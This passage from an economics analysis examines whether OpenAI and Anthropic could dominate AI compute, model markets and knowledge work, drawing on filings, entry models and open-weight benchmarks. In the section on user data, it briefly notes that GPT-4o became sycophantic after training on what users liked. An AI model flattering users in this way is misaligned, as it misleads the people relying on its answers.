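For the forecast to hold, OpenAI and Anthropic must operate about 91 gigawatts between them by the end of 2028. Their announced plans come to roughly half of that. Michael Parekh's *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in April it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. A later issue of his newsletter shows Anthropic with 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and just over 15 in 2028. If OpenAI met its target two years early, the two companies would have about 45 gigawatts at the end of 2028. That is 23 per cent of the world's power capacity for AI and, on the table's assumptions, about 29 per cent of its computing output.

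The gap appears as early as 2027, the year for which Patel relies on signed contracts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to have capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. If that means 12, the two companies would together add about 10 or 11 gigawatts in 2027. That is about a fifth of the 50 gigawatts Patel expects the world to add, and about half the share he forecasts for them.

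His firm sells detailed research on data centres, so he may know of contracts that have not been announced. Some public evidence also supports higher figures. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, understood from a conference call by the chip company Broadcom that Anthropic's demand would be 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. If both figures are additions, Anthropic would finish 2028 with at least 20 gigawatts. With OpenAI at 30, the two would have a quarter of the world's power.

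Plans have also grown quickly. Anthropic had told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. Nine months later, Parekh notes, reporters had counted $517 billion in deals over a longer period, for at least 14.8 gigawatts. OpenAI raised its forecast of compute spending through 2030 from $665 billion to about $750 billion within the year. The first buildings at Project Rainier opened 16 months after work began, so contracts signed as late as mid-2027 could still add capacity before 2029. But the companies would need to double their plans by mid-2027, and other buyers will have reserved many of the chips.

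Anthropic's amended share prospectus of 2 November 2026 gives the fullest account of what either company owes. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports total purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Earlier totals were lower partly because they left out some leases. The sum does not look large enough to buy a dominant position once it is spread over the length of the contracts, some of which run for 20 years. At $10–15 million per megawatt, 91 gigawatts would cost $0.9–1.4 trillion in a single year, and Anthropic's half would be $455–680 billion.

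Anthropic may also receive more or less than the $895.4 billion suggests. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, find $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry a right to cancel. Nearly all of that spending falls after September 2027, when growth must be fastest for the forecast to hold. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) points to a further $150–175 billion of expected compute payments outside the stated total.

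### Whether revenue can pay for it

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue grew 47 per cent over the quarter, down from 144 per cent in the previous one. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

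This is consistent with a bidding war. Anthropic wanted more compute than it had reserved and paid extra to get it at once. It could afford to, since it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without the non-cash donation charge. But the extra compute did reduce its margins. The company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donations, fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

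The slower growth has at least three explanations. Patel, speaking in August, thought that Anthropic was shifting a larger share of its new compute from customers to research, which would hold back sales for a while and perhaps raise them later. Mowshowitz blames a temporary dip in the quality of its models relative to its rivals' and expects growth to pick up again. Price competition also contributed; Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. When developers compete on price, customers keep more of the value and developers have less to spend on chips.

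Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year. By a rough calculation, the forecast requires that revenue to grow by 24 to 29 per cent every quarter for nine quarters, to match a yearly compute bill of $455–680 billion by the last quarter of 2028. Even then, nothing would be left for staff or profit. The third quarter's growth rate would be more than enough if it lasted, but Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline over time, as Kahn reports from the first version of the prospectus.

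Anthropic looks able to pay for its compute in the near term. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's longer-term compute payments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027, two-thirds of its revenue at the current rate. Two contracts with SpaceX would cost up to another $3.1 billion a month. OpenAI has less revenue, which Parekh puts at over $40 billion a year in July, compared with more than $65 billion for Anthropic by September.

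### Who would have to sell

If two companies took three-quarters of the 70 gigawatts added in 2028, everyone else would share 17.5 gigawatts. Patel expects China to add 5–10 gigawatts of its own chips that year, which would leave perhaps 7.5–12.5 for everyone else outside China. That would have to cover Google's search engine and Gemini models, Meta's advertising, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX's models and every start-up. At the end of 2025, Google and Meta used at least a fifth of the world's AI compute for their own purposes. Those two alone would need about 14 gigawatts of the 2028 additions to keep that share.

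They might let it fall if renting to Anthropic paid better. Google has invested in Anthropic and gains from its success. Renting out chips also earns a hyperscaler money immediately, while an internal project may take years to do so. Even so, Patel doubts that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell so much compute. He calls Meta and SpaceX the only plausible third competitors because they are holding on to compute that they could use or rent out. A hyperscaler that believed the forecast would have a strong reason to keep its chips, since renting them out would help two competitors get further ahead.

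SpaceX could quickly take back the capacity it supplies to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that it could give notice on the first contract in January 2027 and have that capacity back by early April. The second contract could end by late May. Much of the replacement capacity Anthropic has arranged would not yet be running. Anthropic can cancel on the same terms, which protects it if demand falls but helps it little during a shortage.

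Chip suppliers may also prefer a wider spread of customers. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Patel argues that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is trying to create a multipolar market by financing "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia has an interest in their survival because Google and Amazon design chips that compete with its own, OpenAI is developing one, and a supplier with many customers is in a better position to set prices than one with two or three.

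Nvidia's support spreads out the ownership of compute, but the forecast is about who uses it. Neoclouds need customers, and the largest available are the companies whose share the forecast is about. In August 2026 Anthropic signed contracts with two neoclouds, Lambda and the British company Nscale, for at least 460 megawatts, an order Parekh values at $80 billion. Unless Nvidia also cares who rents its chips, its money could help build capacity for the two leaders.

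### If the money runs out

Patel's firm expects about $11 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029, and companies would have to borrow about $5 trillion of it. The hyperscalers paid for most of the earlier expansion from their profits, but he says they now spend all the cash they generate and are borrowing more. He expects Meta, which recently borrowed at 5 to 6 per cent, to be willing to pay 8 per cent. Higher interest rates would make many data centres too expensive to build, and local opposition to new sites could slow construction further.

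Anthropic's position depends on other companies' ability to borrow. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) contrasts the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed that had not yet begun. The owners of those future data centres will use Anthropic's promise to pay to raise money. If lenders lost confidence in that promise, part of the capacity would never be built. Forlini lists potential financing from three suppliers: $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. This would make Anthropic more dependent on companies that also sell to its rivals or compete with it.

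A shortage of finance would reduce how much compute every company adds, so its effect on shares is hard to predict. It would probably hurt smaller developers first, because they have less cash and no comparable revenue. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a collapse like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. On this view, a government that waited for the market to reduce concentration could end up with fewer competitors to protect.

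The argument is plausible, but OpenAI and Anthropic might not be the buyers in such a collapse. Both have promised to pay for compute for years ahead, and they would still owe that money if demand fell. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own their hardware and have large businesses outside AI, so they would be better placed to buy a failing developer or take back its chips. Chips also lose value faster than railway track. If output per watt doubles every year, a data centre full of three-year-old processors does an eighth of the work of a new one that draws the same power. The sites and their grid connections, the models and the staff would keep their value longer. A bust could therefore prove Patel's forecast wrong and still leave compute with fewer companies, most likely the hyperscalers.

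## Judging whether two leaders could keep rivals out

If OpenAI and Anthropic came to hold most of the world's compute, other developers' ability to sell good alternatives would depend largely on costs. A developer pays the same for research and training whether a thousand customers use the model or a hundred million. A developer with many customers can spread this fixed cost over more sales than a small rival can, which favours a market with few firms.

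### How many developers a market can support

A simple entry model gives a rough idea of how few. Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on AI models, and each developer must pay a fixed cost F every year to keep its models competitive. The N developers are identical and sell interchangeable models. They compete in the way the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838, each choosing how much to sell given what the others sell. Under these assumptions, the margin over the cost of serving is 1/N of the price, so it is half the price with two developers and a quarter with four. Each developer takes in S/N and keeps 1/N of it. Before paying its fixed cost, it earns

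S/N × 1/N = S/N².

New developers enter as long as they can earn more than F. Entry stops when S/N² equals F, which leaves about √(S/F) firms.

If S is $400 billion and F is $25 billion, four developers survive, and each earns just enough to cover its fixed cost. A fifth would cut each developer's earnings to $16 billion, and all five would lose money. The number of survivors rises with the square root of S, so the market must grow fourfold to support twice as many developers. This is because each entrant takes customers from the others and also pushes down the price.

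| Customer spending a year (S) | Fixed cost per developer (F) | Developers that survive | Price as a multiple of serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 billion | $20 billion | 3 | 1.5 |
| $400 billion | $25 billion | 4 | 1.33 |
| $800 billion | $25 billion | 5 | 1.25 |
| $800 billion | $50 billion | 4 | 1.33 |
| $800 billion | $100 billion | 2 | 2 |

The first row is close to the position in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $110 billion a year. If that was 60 per cent of the world total, their share in Counterpoint's figures for early 2026, customers were spending about $180 billion a year. Anthropic was spending roughly $20 billion a year on computing for research and future models. With these inputs the model predicts three developers, which fits the lead held by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the inputs are so rough that the match is partly luck. If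 customers spent $400 billion a year, a third developer could break even unless F exceeded about $44 billion.

The model also assumes that total spending stays the same when prices fall, which requires use to rise by about 1 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports use on the model marketplace OpenRouter in tokens, the pieces of text that developers charge for. In the second quarter of 2026, a 1 per cent fall in price went with a 5.5 per cent rise in use, so the assumption was far from true there. By the fourth quarter the rise was only 1.2 per cent, which made the assumption nearly true. If the wider market is moving the same way, further price cuts will add little to total spending and so do little to make room for more developers.

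### When fixed costs grow with the market

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton pointed out that firms often choose their own fixed costs. Where customers readily switch to a better product, a bigger market makes it worth spending more on quality, and rivals have to match the spending or leave. F then rises with S, and growth brings no new entrants. If each developer's fixed costs equal a sixteenth of total customer spending, four developers survive whether the market is worth $400 billion or $4 trillion. If F rises faster than S, some existing firms have to leave. Sutton worked out the argument using food and drink companies, which compete through advertising.

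AI developers compete through research and training, and cheaper hardware doesn't necessarily reduce what they spend on it. Hao and Merrill (2026) calculate how much a profit-maximising developer would spend on training in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*. If compute limits the developer, it responds to better hardware by training a larger model on more data. Under their middle assumption about demand, its training bill then rises roughly in proportion to the number of calculations a dollar buys. If data limits it instead, the bill falls as hardware improves. The analysis assumes a monopolist, so it explains why F might grow but can't show how many firms would remain.

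Anthropic's accounts fit Sutton's argument fairly well. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates, based on Anthropic's prospectus, that put the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, between 65 and 85 per cent. The range depends on how analysts treat free users and payments to cloud partners. Even without the charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 would have been only about 8 per cent of revenue. Most of the rest of the margin was spent on the compute and research needed to stay ahead. A new rival would have to match much of that spending before it had Anthropic's revenue.

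### The case for lasting concentration

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have made the best-known argument that AI is a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can supply at lower cost than two. Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning meets this condition because training is expensive and each query is cheap.

The condition is easy to meet. If a firm's costs are a fixed amount F plus a constant amount per answer, two firms always cost more than one because they pay F twice. The entry model has these costs, yet it can support four developers, three of which spend a combined $75 billion a year duplicating the first one's work. Customers may still be better off with four developers than with two. Four charge a third more than the cost of serving, while two charge double that cost, so customers get 50% more for the same money from four.

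Narechania and Sitaraman's argument therefore depends on more than a high fixed cost. They also assume that a rival must repeat most of the leader's spending, and that a developer with more users collects more data, improves its models and so attracts still more users. Narechania accepts that several firms can coexist if their customers want different things.

Two other studies start from similar costs. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, adds economies of scope, meaning that a developer can use one expensive model for many different jobs. Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk examined the model market in 2024 for the research organisation RAND, using the standard conditions for natural monopoly. In their *Minnesota Law Review* essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Goldstein and Salib treat Narechania and Sitaraman's economics as broadly representative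 of both studies. They point out that all this work predates the cheap, capable models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It also predates the "reasoning" models that learn mainly by solving problems. The assumption that followers must pay what leaders paid is therefore the most outdated.

In *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, written after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Marty and Warin (2025) still expect concentration. They accept that clever design can reduce the compute a developer needs, but argue that having far more compute and data remains an advantage. They assume that ten times as much of either can bring a disproportionate improvement. If so, a leader that adopts DeepSeek's methods can use the compute it saves to train a larger model and stay ahead.

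Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, turn the argument about user data into a mathematical model. Four developers compete, and better AI models win more users. Their use generates training data, which loses value as people's questions change. The result depends on how efficiently a developer turns use into training data, divided by how quickly the data loses value. In their simulations, if this ratio is below about 1.5, a developer that starts with 10 per cent more data gradually loses its advantage and the four end up with equal shares. Above about 1.5, its lead grows until it has the whole market. They argue that breaking up the winner would then fail because one developer would take over the market again.

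Zhang and Zhang's threshold of 1.5 depends on strong assumptions. They assume that doubling both data and compute multiplies capability by about two and a half, and that customers respond sharply to small differences in quality. Their equations for how a developer improves leave out copying, although they mention it as a risk. They did not measure the ratio for real companies, and chose 1.2 as their baseline because it lies below the threshold. Some of their results are also hard to reconcile. In one simulation, a leader that stops research loses 23 per cent of its market share a year, which would leave it with about half after three years, but they report that it has almost none. Their work shows how learning from users could tip a market, but the threshold is not a reliable guide to whether this market will tip.

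### Why followers may catch up cheaply

Goldstein and Salib argue that a developer willing to wait six months can cheaply train a model as good as today's best. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on V3, which came out 21 months later and performed much better. Part of the saving came from better methods, which Epoch AI estimates halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability about every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a developer can spend much less than the leader and end up only slightly behind.

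Better methods alone do not make it cheap to follow a leading developer. If costs halve every eight months, a developer that waits six months saves about 40 per cent. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3, the cost would have fallen from $100 million to about $16 million, three times the $5 million DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, and SemiAnalysis has objected that it leaves out the research needed to develop the method. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out such costs too, and that others can now repeat the work for about $5 million. A follower therefore saves mostly by skipping the leader's failed experiments. That saving can be large, since Dylan Patel estimates that a typical leading developer uses five times as much compute on research as on final training runs.

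Followers can also train on a leader's answers, a technique called distillation. American developers and security agencies acted against it in 2026. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on Chinese models, 佘 (2026) describes two quiet months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, when critics claimed that Chinese progress had depended on copying. 佘 offers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in October, as a direct counterexample. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reports that it is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July. The counterexample is therefore weaker than it looks, because the underlying model was finished before the quiet period began.

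Goldstein and Salib are least persuasive on the size of the fixed cost. They rightly compare it with the size of the market, as the entry model does, but their example is a $1 billion training run, about 8 per cent of OpenAI's $13 billion annual revenue. Anthropic's computing costs for research and future models were 60 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. That higher share is closer to what a company must spend to compete at the frontier, though a developer content to follow could spend much less.

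Their argument about user data is better. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This depends more on good problems and realistic practice environments than on records of users' chats. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Anthropic is also evidence for the argument, since it has some of the most capable models but far fewer users than OpenAI, Google or Meta.

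However, chats may be the wrong data to count. A programmer who accepts or rejects a model's work on a real project gives a clear signal about its quality, and Anthropic has many such customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies one technical area where closed developers can dominate open-weight models, possibly by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. If this becomes the main way to improve models that do long office tasks, learning from users could become a serious barrier to rivals.

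### Rankings, usage and prices in late 2026

At least one other company, Google, has been able to stay at the frontier. Its Gemini 4 models have been at or near the top of the rankings since October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which Gemini 4 Argon tied at 53 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Google is also gaining some paying customers. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's on that marketplace on 30 November, though this was only a single day. But Google owns more AI compute than anyone else and can pay for research out of its advertising profits, so its recovery is weak evidence that a start-up could enter.

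Open-weight models are the better test of entry. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. A lag of three or four months is much too short for a natural monopoly like a railway, where a second company would need years to build a line.

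SemiAnalysis thinks open-weight developers are getting faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each opened by a new kind of closed model, and finds that the time needed to match that model has halved with each era. Matching OpenAI's first reasoning model took 8.5 months, and matching the first dependable agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer, took five to six. But OpenAI and Anthropic have sped up too. Together they now release a model every 51 days on average, down from one every 120 days in the previous era. This helps explain why the lag behind the newest models has changed so little. Raschka finds that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, while Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

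The gap between open and closed models is probably wider than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, so those results are less informative about other work. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. Raschka notes that closed developers may also reach a given score internally long before they release a model that does.

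The capability gap can also reopen quickly. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points, because newer closed models had come out.

Usage figures from Vercel's model gateway and OpenRouter probably overstate the followers' success, because these services attract developers who shop around. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models processed 56 per cent of the tokens passing through the gateway run by Vercel, an American software company, in August. Yicai Global (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, reports that Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one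 week of November. Few of the American businesses that Ramp tracks use platforms that serve open-weight models, and nearly all of those that do also pay OpenAI or Anthropic. For now, most American companies that use Chinese models appear to be adding a cheap supplier to an expensive one. Lambert (2026), who collects such data, calls all the measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?*.

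According to Nicolas, closed models accounted for only 30 per cent of paid tokens on OpenRouter in October but 72 per cent of spending. Nicolas also puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined share of corporate AI spending at 86 per cent, up from 67 per cent a year earlier. If that is right, the business market has moved much closer to a duopoly since 2025, even though rivals' models have stayed only months behind.

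### Old capabilities and new ones

Both trends are possible because cheap copying mainly limits what a leader can charge for things that older models can already do. Suppose a programming job is worth $100 to a company, and an open-weight model can do it with $5 of computing. The leader can charge about $5 plus whatever the company will pay for convenience and reliability. If only the leader's newest model can do the job, the price can be close to $100. Three or four months later, an open-weight model can do it too, and the price falls toward $5. But Nicolas puts the median interval between the two leaders' releases at eight weeks, so by then they are selling a newer model.

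Prices have followed this pattern. Nicolas cites estimates that a given level of capability becomes 10 to 13 times cheaper each year. Text as good as that of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. The table shows average prices on OpenRouter in 2026, which depend on which models people bought.

| OpenRouter, 2026 | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, average price per million tokens | $1.21 | $0.52 |
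| Open-weight models, average price per million tokens | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price as a multiple of the open-weight price | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Open-weight share of paid tokens | 32% | 70% |

The average price of open-weight and closed models together fell by about 76 per cent. It would have fallen by 58 per cent if buyers had kept to January's mix of the two, so part of the decline came from customers switching to cheaper open-weight models. The price of closed models fell by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with secure market power. Yet their premium over open-weight models grew, though buyers of open-weight models may have moved to smaller ones, which would exaggerate the growth. Even so, customers clearly do not regard the two kinds as interchangeable.

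Anthropic's gross margin of 65 to 85 per cent is well above the 50 per cent that even a duopolist has in the entry model. But the model assumes identical products and enough chips for everyone, and neither assumption holds. A large margin can therefore come from a temporary lead or a shortage of compute, and does not prove that rivals are shut out.

A leader's advantage can also grow while its lead in months stays the same. Few customers will pay much to get slightly better prose three months early, but a three-month lead may be worth a great deal if the newer model can do a week's work unaided or speed up the leader's own research. Goldstein and Salib see some benefit in this arrangement, because temporary profits reward developers for advancing the frontier and followers soon compete those profits away. But this works only as long as followers can keep up.

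### Why open weights still need compute

Downloading a model saves the cost of training it but not the cost of running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to Franzen. At one byte each, they fill three terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need 38 chips just to hold one copy, or 19 if it compressed the parameters to half a byte each. Serving many customers takes many copies, so most companies rent access from a specialist host. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

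These hosts are vulnerable if OpenAI and Anthropic outbid everyone else for chips. Competition keeps the hosts' margins thin, so they would have to pass most of any rent increase on to customers. At October's prices, open-weight models could triple in price and still cost about half as much as closed ones, so they would keep many of their customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic could then charge more for older capabilities too, because the alternative would be more expensive. Open-weight competition is therefore weakest when the two leaders outbid everyone else for chips, which is what a compute cap is meant to prevent.

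Someone must also pay to train the next open-weight model. Willison reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot began selling access 12 days before it released the weights. Once the weights are public, hosts that paid nothing for the training can undercut it. A developer in that position could wait longer before each release or stop publishing weights. Companies that counted on a free alternative would then depend on a few sellers again.

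### Telling a lasting duopoly from a temporary lead

The most useful evidence would be the prices charged for a fixed set of tasks over the year after an open-weight model can do them equally well. If OpenAI and Anthropic can still charge several times as much as the open-weight model costs, something other than capability is keeping their customers. OpenRouter's average prices can't answer this question because they mix old tasks with new ones. Researchers should also measure how far followers lag behind the leaders, using private tests and customers' own work. An increase from months to more than a year would suggest that followers can no longer copy the methods that matter, while a steady lag would support Goldstein and Salib's argument.

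Market shares are informative mainly when a leader is doing badly. OpenAI's loss of business market share shows that customers do leave, but most of that share went to Anthropic. If the two companies' combined share holds up when both have weak models, they probably have an advantage that others can't easily copy. If Google or a Chinese developer gains share in such a period, the two companies' lead was temporary.

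One test, based on the entry model, is to compare research spending with the size of the market. If the cost of staying competitive grows no faster than total customer spending, the number of firms that can survive should not fall, but if that cost doubles relative to customer spending, a market with room for four firms has room for only two. The third and fourth developers' source of funding would also matter. If they pay for research with money from investors and other businesses rather than from AI sales, they could lose that funding in a downturn.

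The next Chinese model trained from scratch will also help show whether the measures against distillation can hold rivals back. Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show how much Chinese developers need access to American models' answers, because Moonshot built it on a model from before the quiet months. If the next model trained from scratch is again three or four months behind, Chinese developers can probably follow without that access. If it is a year behind, American developers have found a way to slow their closest followers that does not depend on owning more chips.

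## Judging whether dominance could spread to knowledge work

Open-weight developers have stayed within months of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two leaders still collect most of what businesses spend on models. Firms that use those models to produce software, legal advice or market research might therefore come to depend on the two companies or lose customers to them. A model company could undercut the applications that other firms build on its model, learn a client's business well enough to compete with it, or keep its best models for its own use. If AI comes to do most of the work, whoever operates the chips would control a large part of the workforce.

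### Competing with customers who build on the model

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) report in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, had built their business around AI from the start. Nearly all of them relied on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Those three developers also sell their own applications, and OpenAI has been buying companies that make applications for programming, personal finance and health.

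A price squeeze is the simplest way to exploit that position. Suppose a rival application charges its customer $15 for a job and pays $10 for the model access it needs. The model company's own application charges the same price for the same job, but the model costs it only $4 to run. If each also spends $3 on everything else, such as engineers, support and sales, the rival makes $2 and the model company makes $8. The table shows what happens if the model company lowers its price and the rival has to match it.

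| Price of both applications | Rival's profit per job | Model company's profit on its own customer | Model company's profit on the rival's customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $2 | $8 | $6 |
| $13 | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| $12 | −$1 | $5 | $6 |
| $10 | −$3 | $3 | $6 |

If the rival charges less than $13, it loses money on every job, even though its own work is as efficient as the model company's. The model company can keep charging $12 indefinitely because it still makes $5 per job.

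But the squeeze also costs the model company money. At $12 it makes $5 on each customer it takes from the rival, less than the $6 it made when the rival served that customer and paid for access. It also gives up $3 on every customer it already had. It profits from the squeeze only if the rival leaves and the price goes back up. Even at $15, it has to win at least three-quarters of the rival's customers to make up for the lost access fees, since $8 from each of three customers equals $6 from each of four. And if another developer sells an equally good model for $8, the rival can switch, make $1 per customer at the lower price and stay in business. A squeeze is therefore a serious threat mainly where the model has no close substitute.

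A developer can get a similar result without cutting a posted price. It could raise the price of access to its models, release new models in its own application first, or sell subscriptions that include far more use than the same money buys through the API. In the European Union, a dominant company that squeezes its rivals' margins can break competition law. American courts have been much less receptive to such claims since the Supreme Court decided *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* in 2009.

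Coding tools provide the best evidence because AI developers' own applications compete most directly with their customers' in programming, where Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex. In 2025, Anthropic stopped supplying Claude to Windsurf altogether, which is a cruder step than a squeeze. Anthropic seems to have wanted to avoid helping OpenAI rather than to weaken independent coding tools in general, but Windsurf's users still lost access.

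Cursor is the leading independent coding tool, and its users can choose among many models, so no single supplier can shut it down. But the suppliers of the most popular coding models are also its strongest competitors. In May 2026 Ramzanali and Wheeler reported that SpaceX had signalled it would probably buy Cursor. They expect a combined company to favour its own Grok models in Cursor and to treat Cursor better than outside developers.

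If SpaceX bought Cursor, Anthropic would also be selling Claude to a competitor's subsidiary, as it might have done with Windsurf. Anthropic would have more reason to keep supplying Claude this time, because SpaceX could retaliate by ending Anthropic's compute leases. Cursor's willingness to consider a sale could mean that staying independent had become hard, or only that SpaceX offered a very good price. Knowing Cursor's margins would help to settle which, especially how much of each dollar of sales it pays to Anthropic and OpenAI.

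Application companies can also lose their business even if model developers treat them fairly. Zhang and Zhang call this the "Wrapper Trap". In their analysis, an application's value comes from "orchestration capital", which includes prompts, specialist knowledge and the software that connects a general model to a particular job. As general models improve, they can do more of this work unaided. For example, a tool that splits long contracts into pieces for a model to read has little to sell once the model can read the whole contract. This result is theoretical, but it fits Dylan Patel's observation that application companies have captured very little of the value from AI so far. A neutrality rule would stop developers discriminating against these companies, but it could not protect them from improvements in the models.

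The best argument that dominance won't spread is that model developers need good applications. In the example above, the developer makes $6 whenever a rival finds a customer the developer would not have reached. A company with a few thousand staff can't learn how every hospital, insurer and building firm works, so in most trades it has good reason to leave applications to others. Programming is unusual because the developers' own engineers are expert users of the product.

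### Learning a client's business

On 14 June 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published an essay warning that a few AI systems could take the returns from whole industries. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* quotes his fear that every company could end up "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". He compared the danger to the outsourcing that hollowed out manufacturing towns.

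Nadella's remedy is for each company to build what he calls a learning loop. The company keeps its data, its tests of a model's work and its record of staff corrections outside any one model, then uses them to improve whichever model it rents. He calls the AI capability a company owns this way "token capital". The loop succeeds if the company can replace the model without losing what it has learned.

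In July he argued that companies pay for a model's work and also give up their knowledge by teaching the model how to do it (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). If a tax adviser corrects a model's treatment of a foreign pension and the correction becomes training data, the next version of the model may get the answer right for every other adviser, and for clients who no longer think they need an adviser.

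Contracts limit how far this can happen. As of 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms barred the two companies from training models on customers' inputs and outputs without permission. Both companies trained on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out, so an employee who pasted a client's papers into a personal account could expose material that the employer's contract would have protected. The business terms also barred customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. Nadella objects to this restriction because the developers trained freely on the open internet.

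If the firm has a business contract and the developer keeps to such terms, the tax adviser's correction never reaches the next model. The developer can still see which customers are growing and how much they use, which may help it decide which application to build next. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar model companies from using customers' data to make copycat products. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, since an outsider can rarely tell whether a new product came from a customer's data or from market reports that everyone reads.

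Developers can also buy professional knowledge openly, by paying lawyers, doctors and bankers to write exercises for models and grade the answers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 206 realistic tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, assembled using only 14 specialist data suppliers. Knowledge that thousands of professionals share is therefore hard for any one client to protect. A bank's own trading records or a law firm's past negotiations are much easier to protect, because nobody else can sell them.

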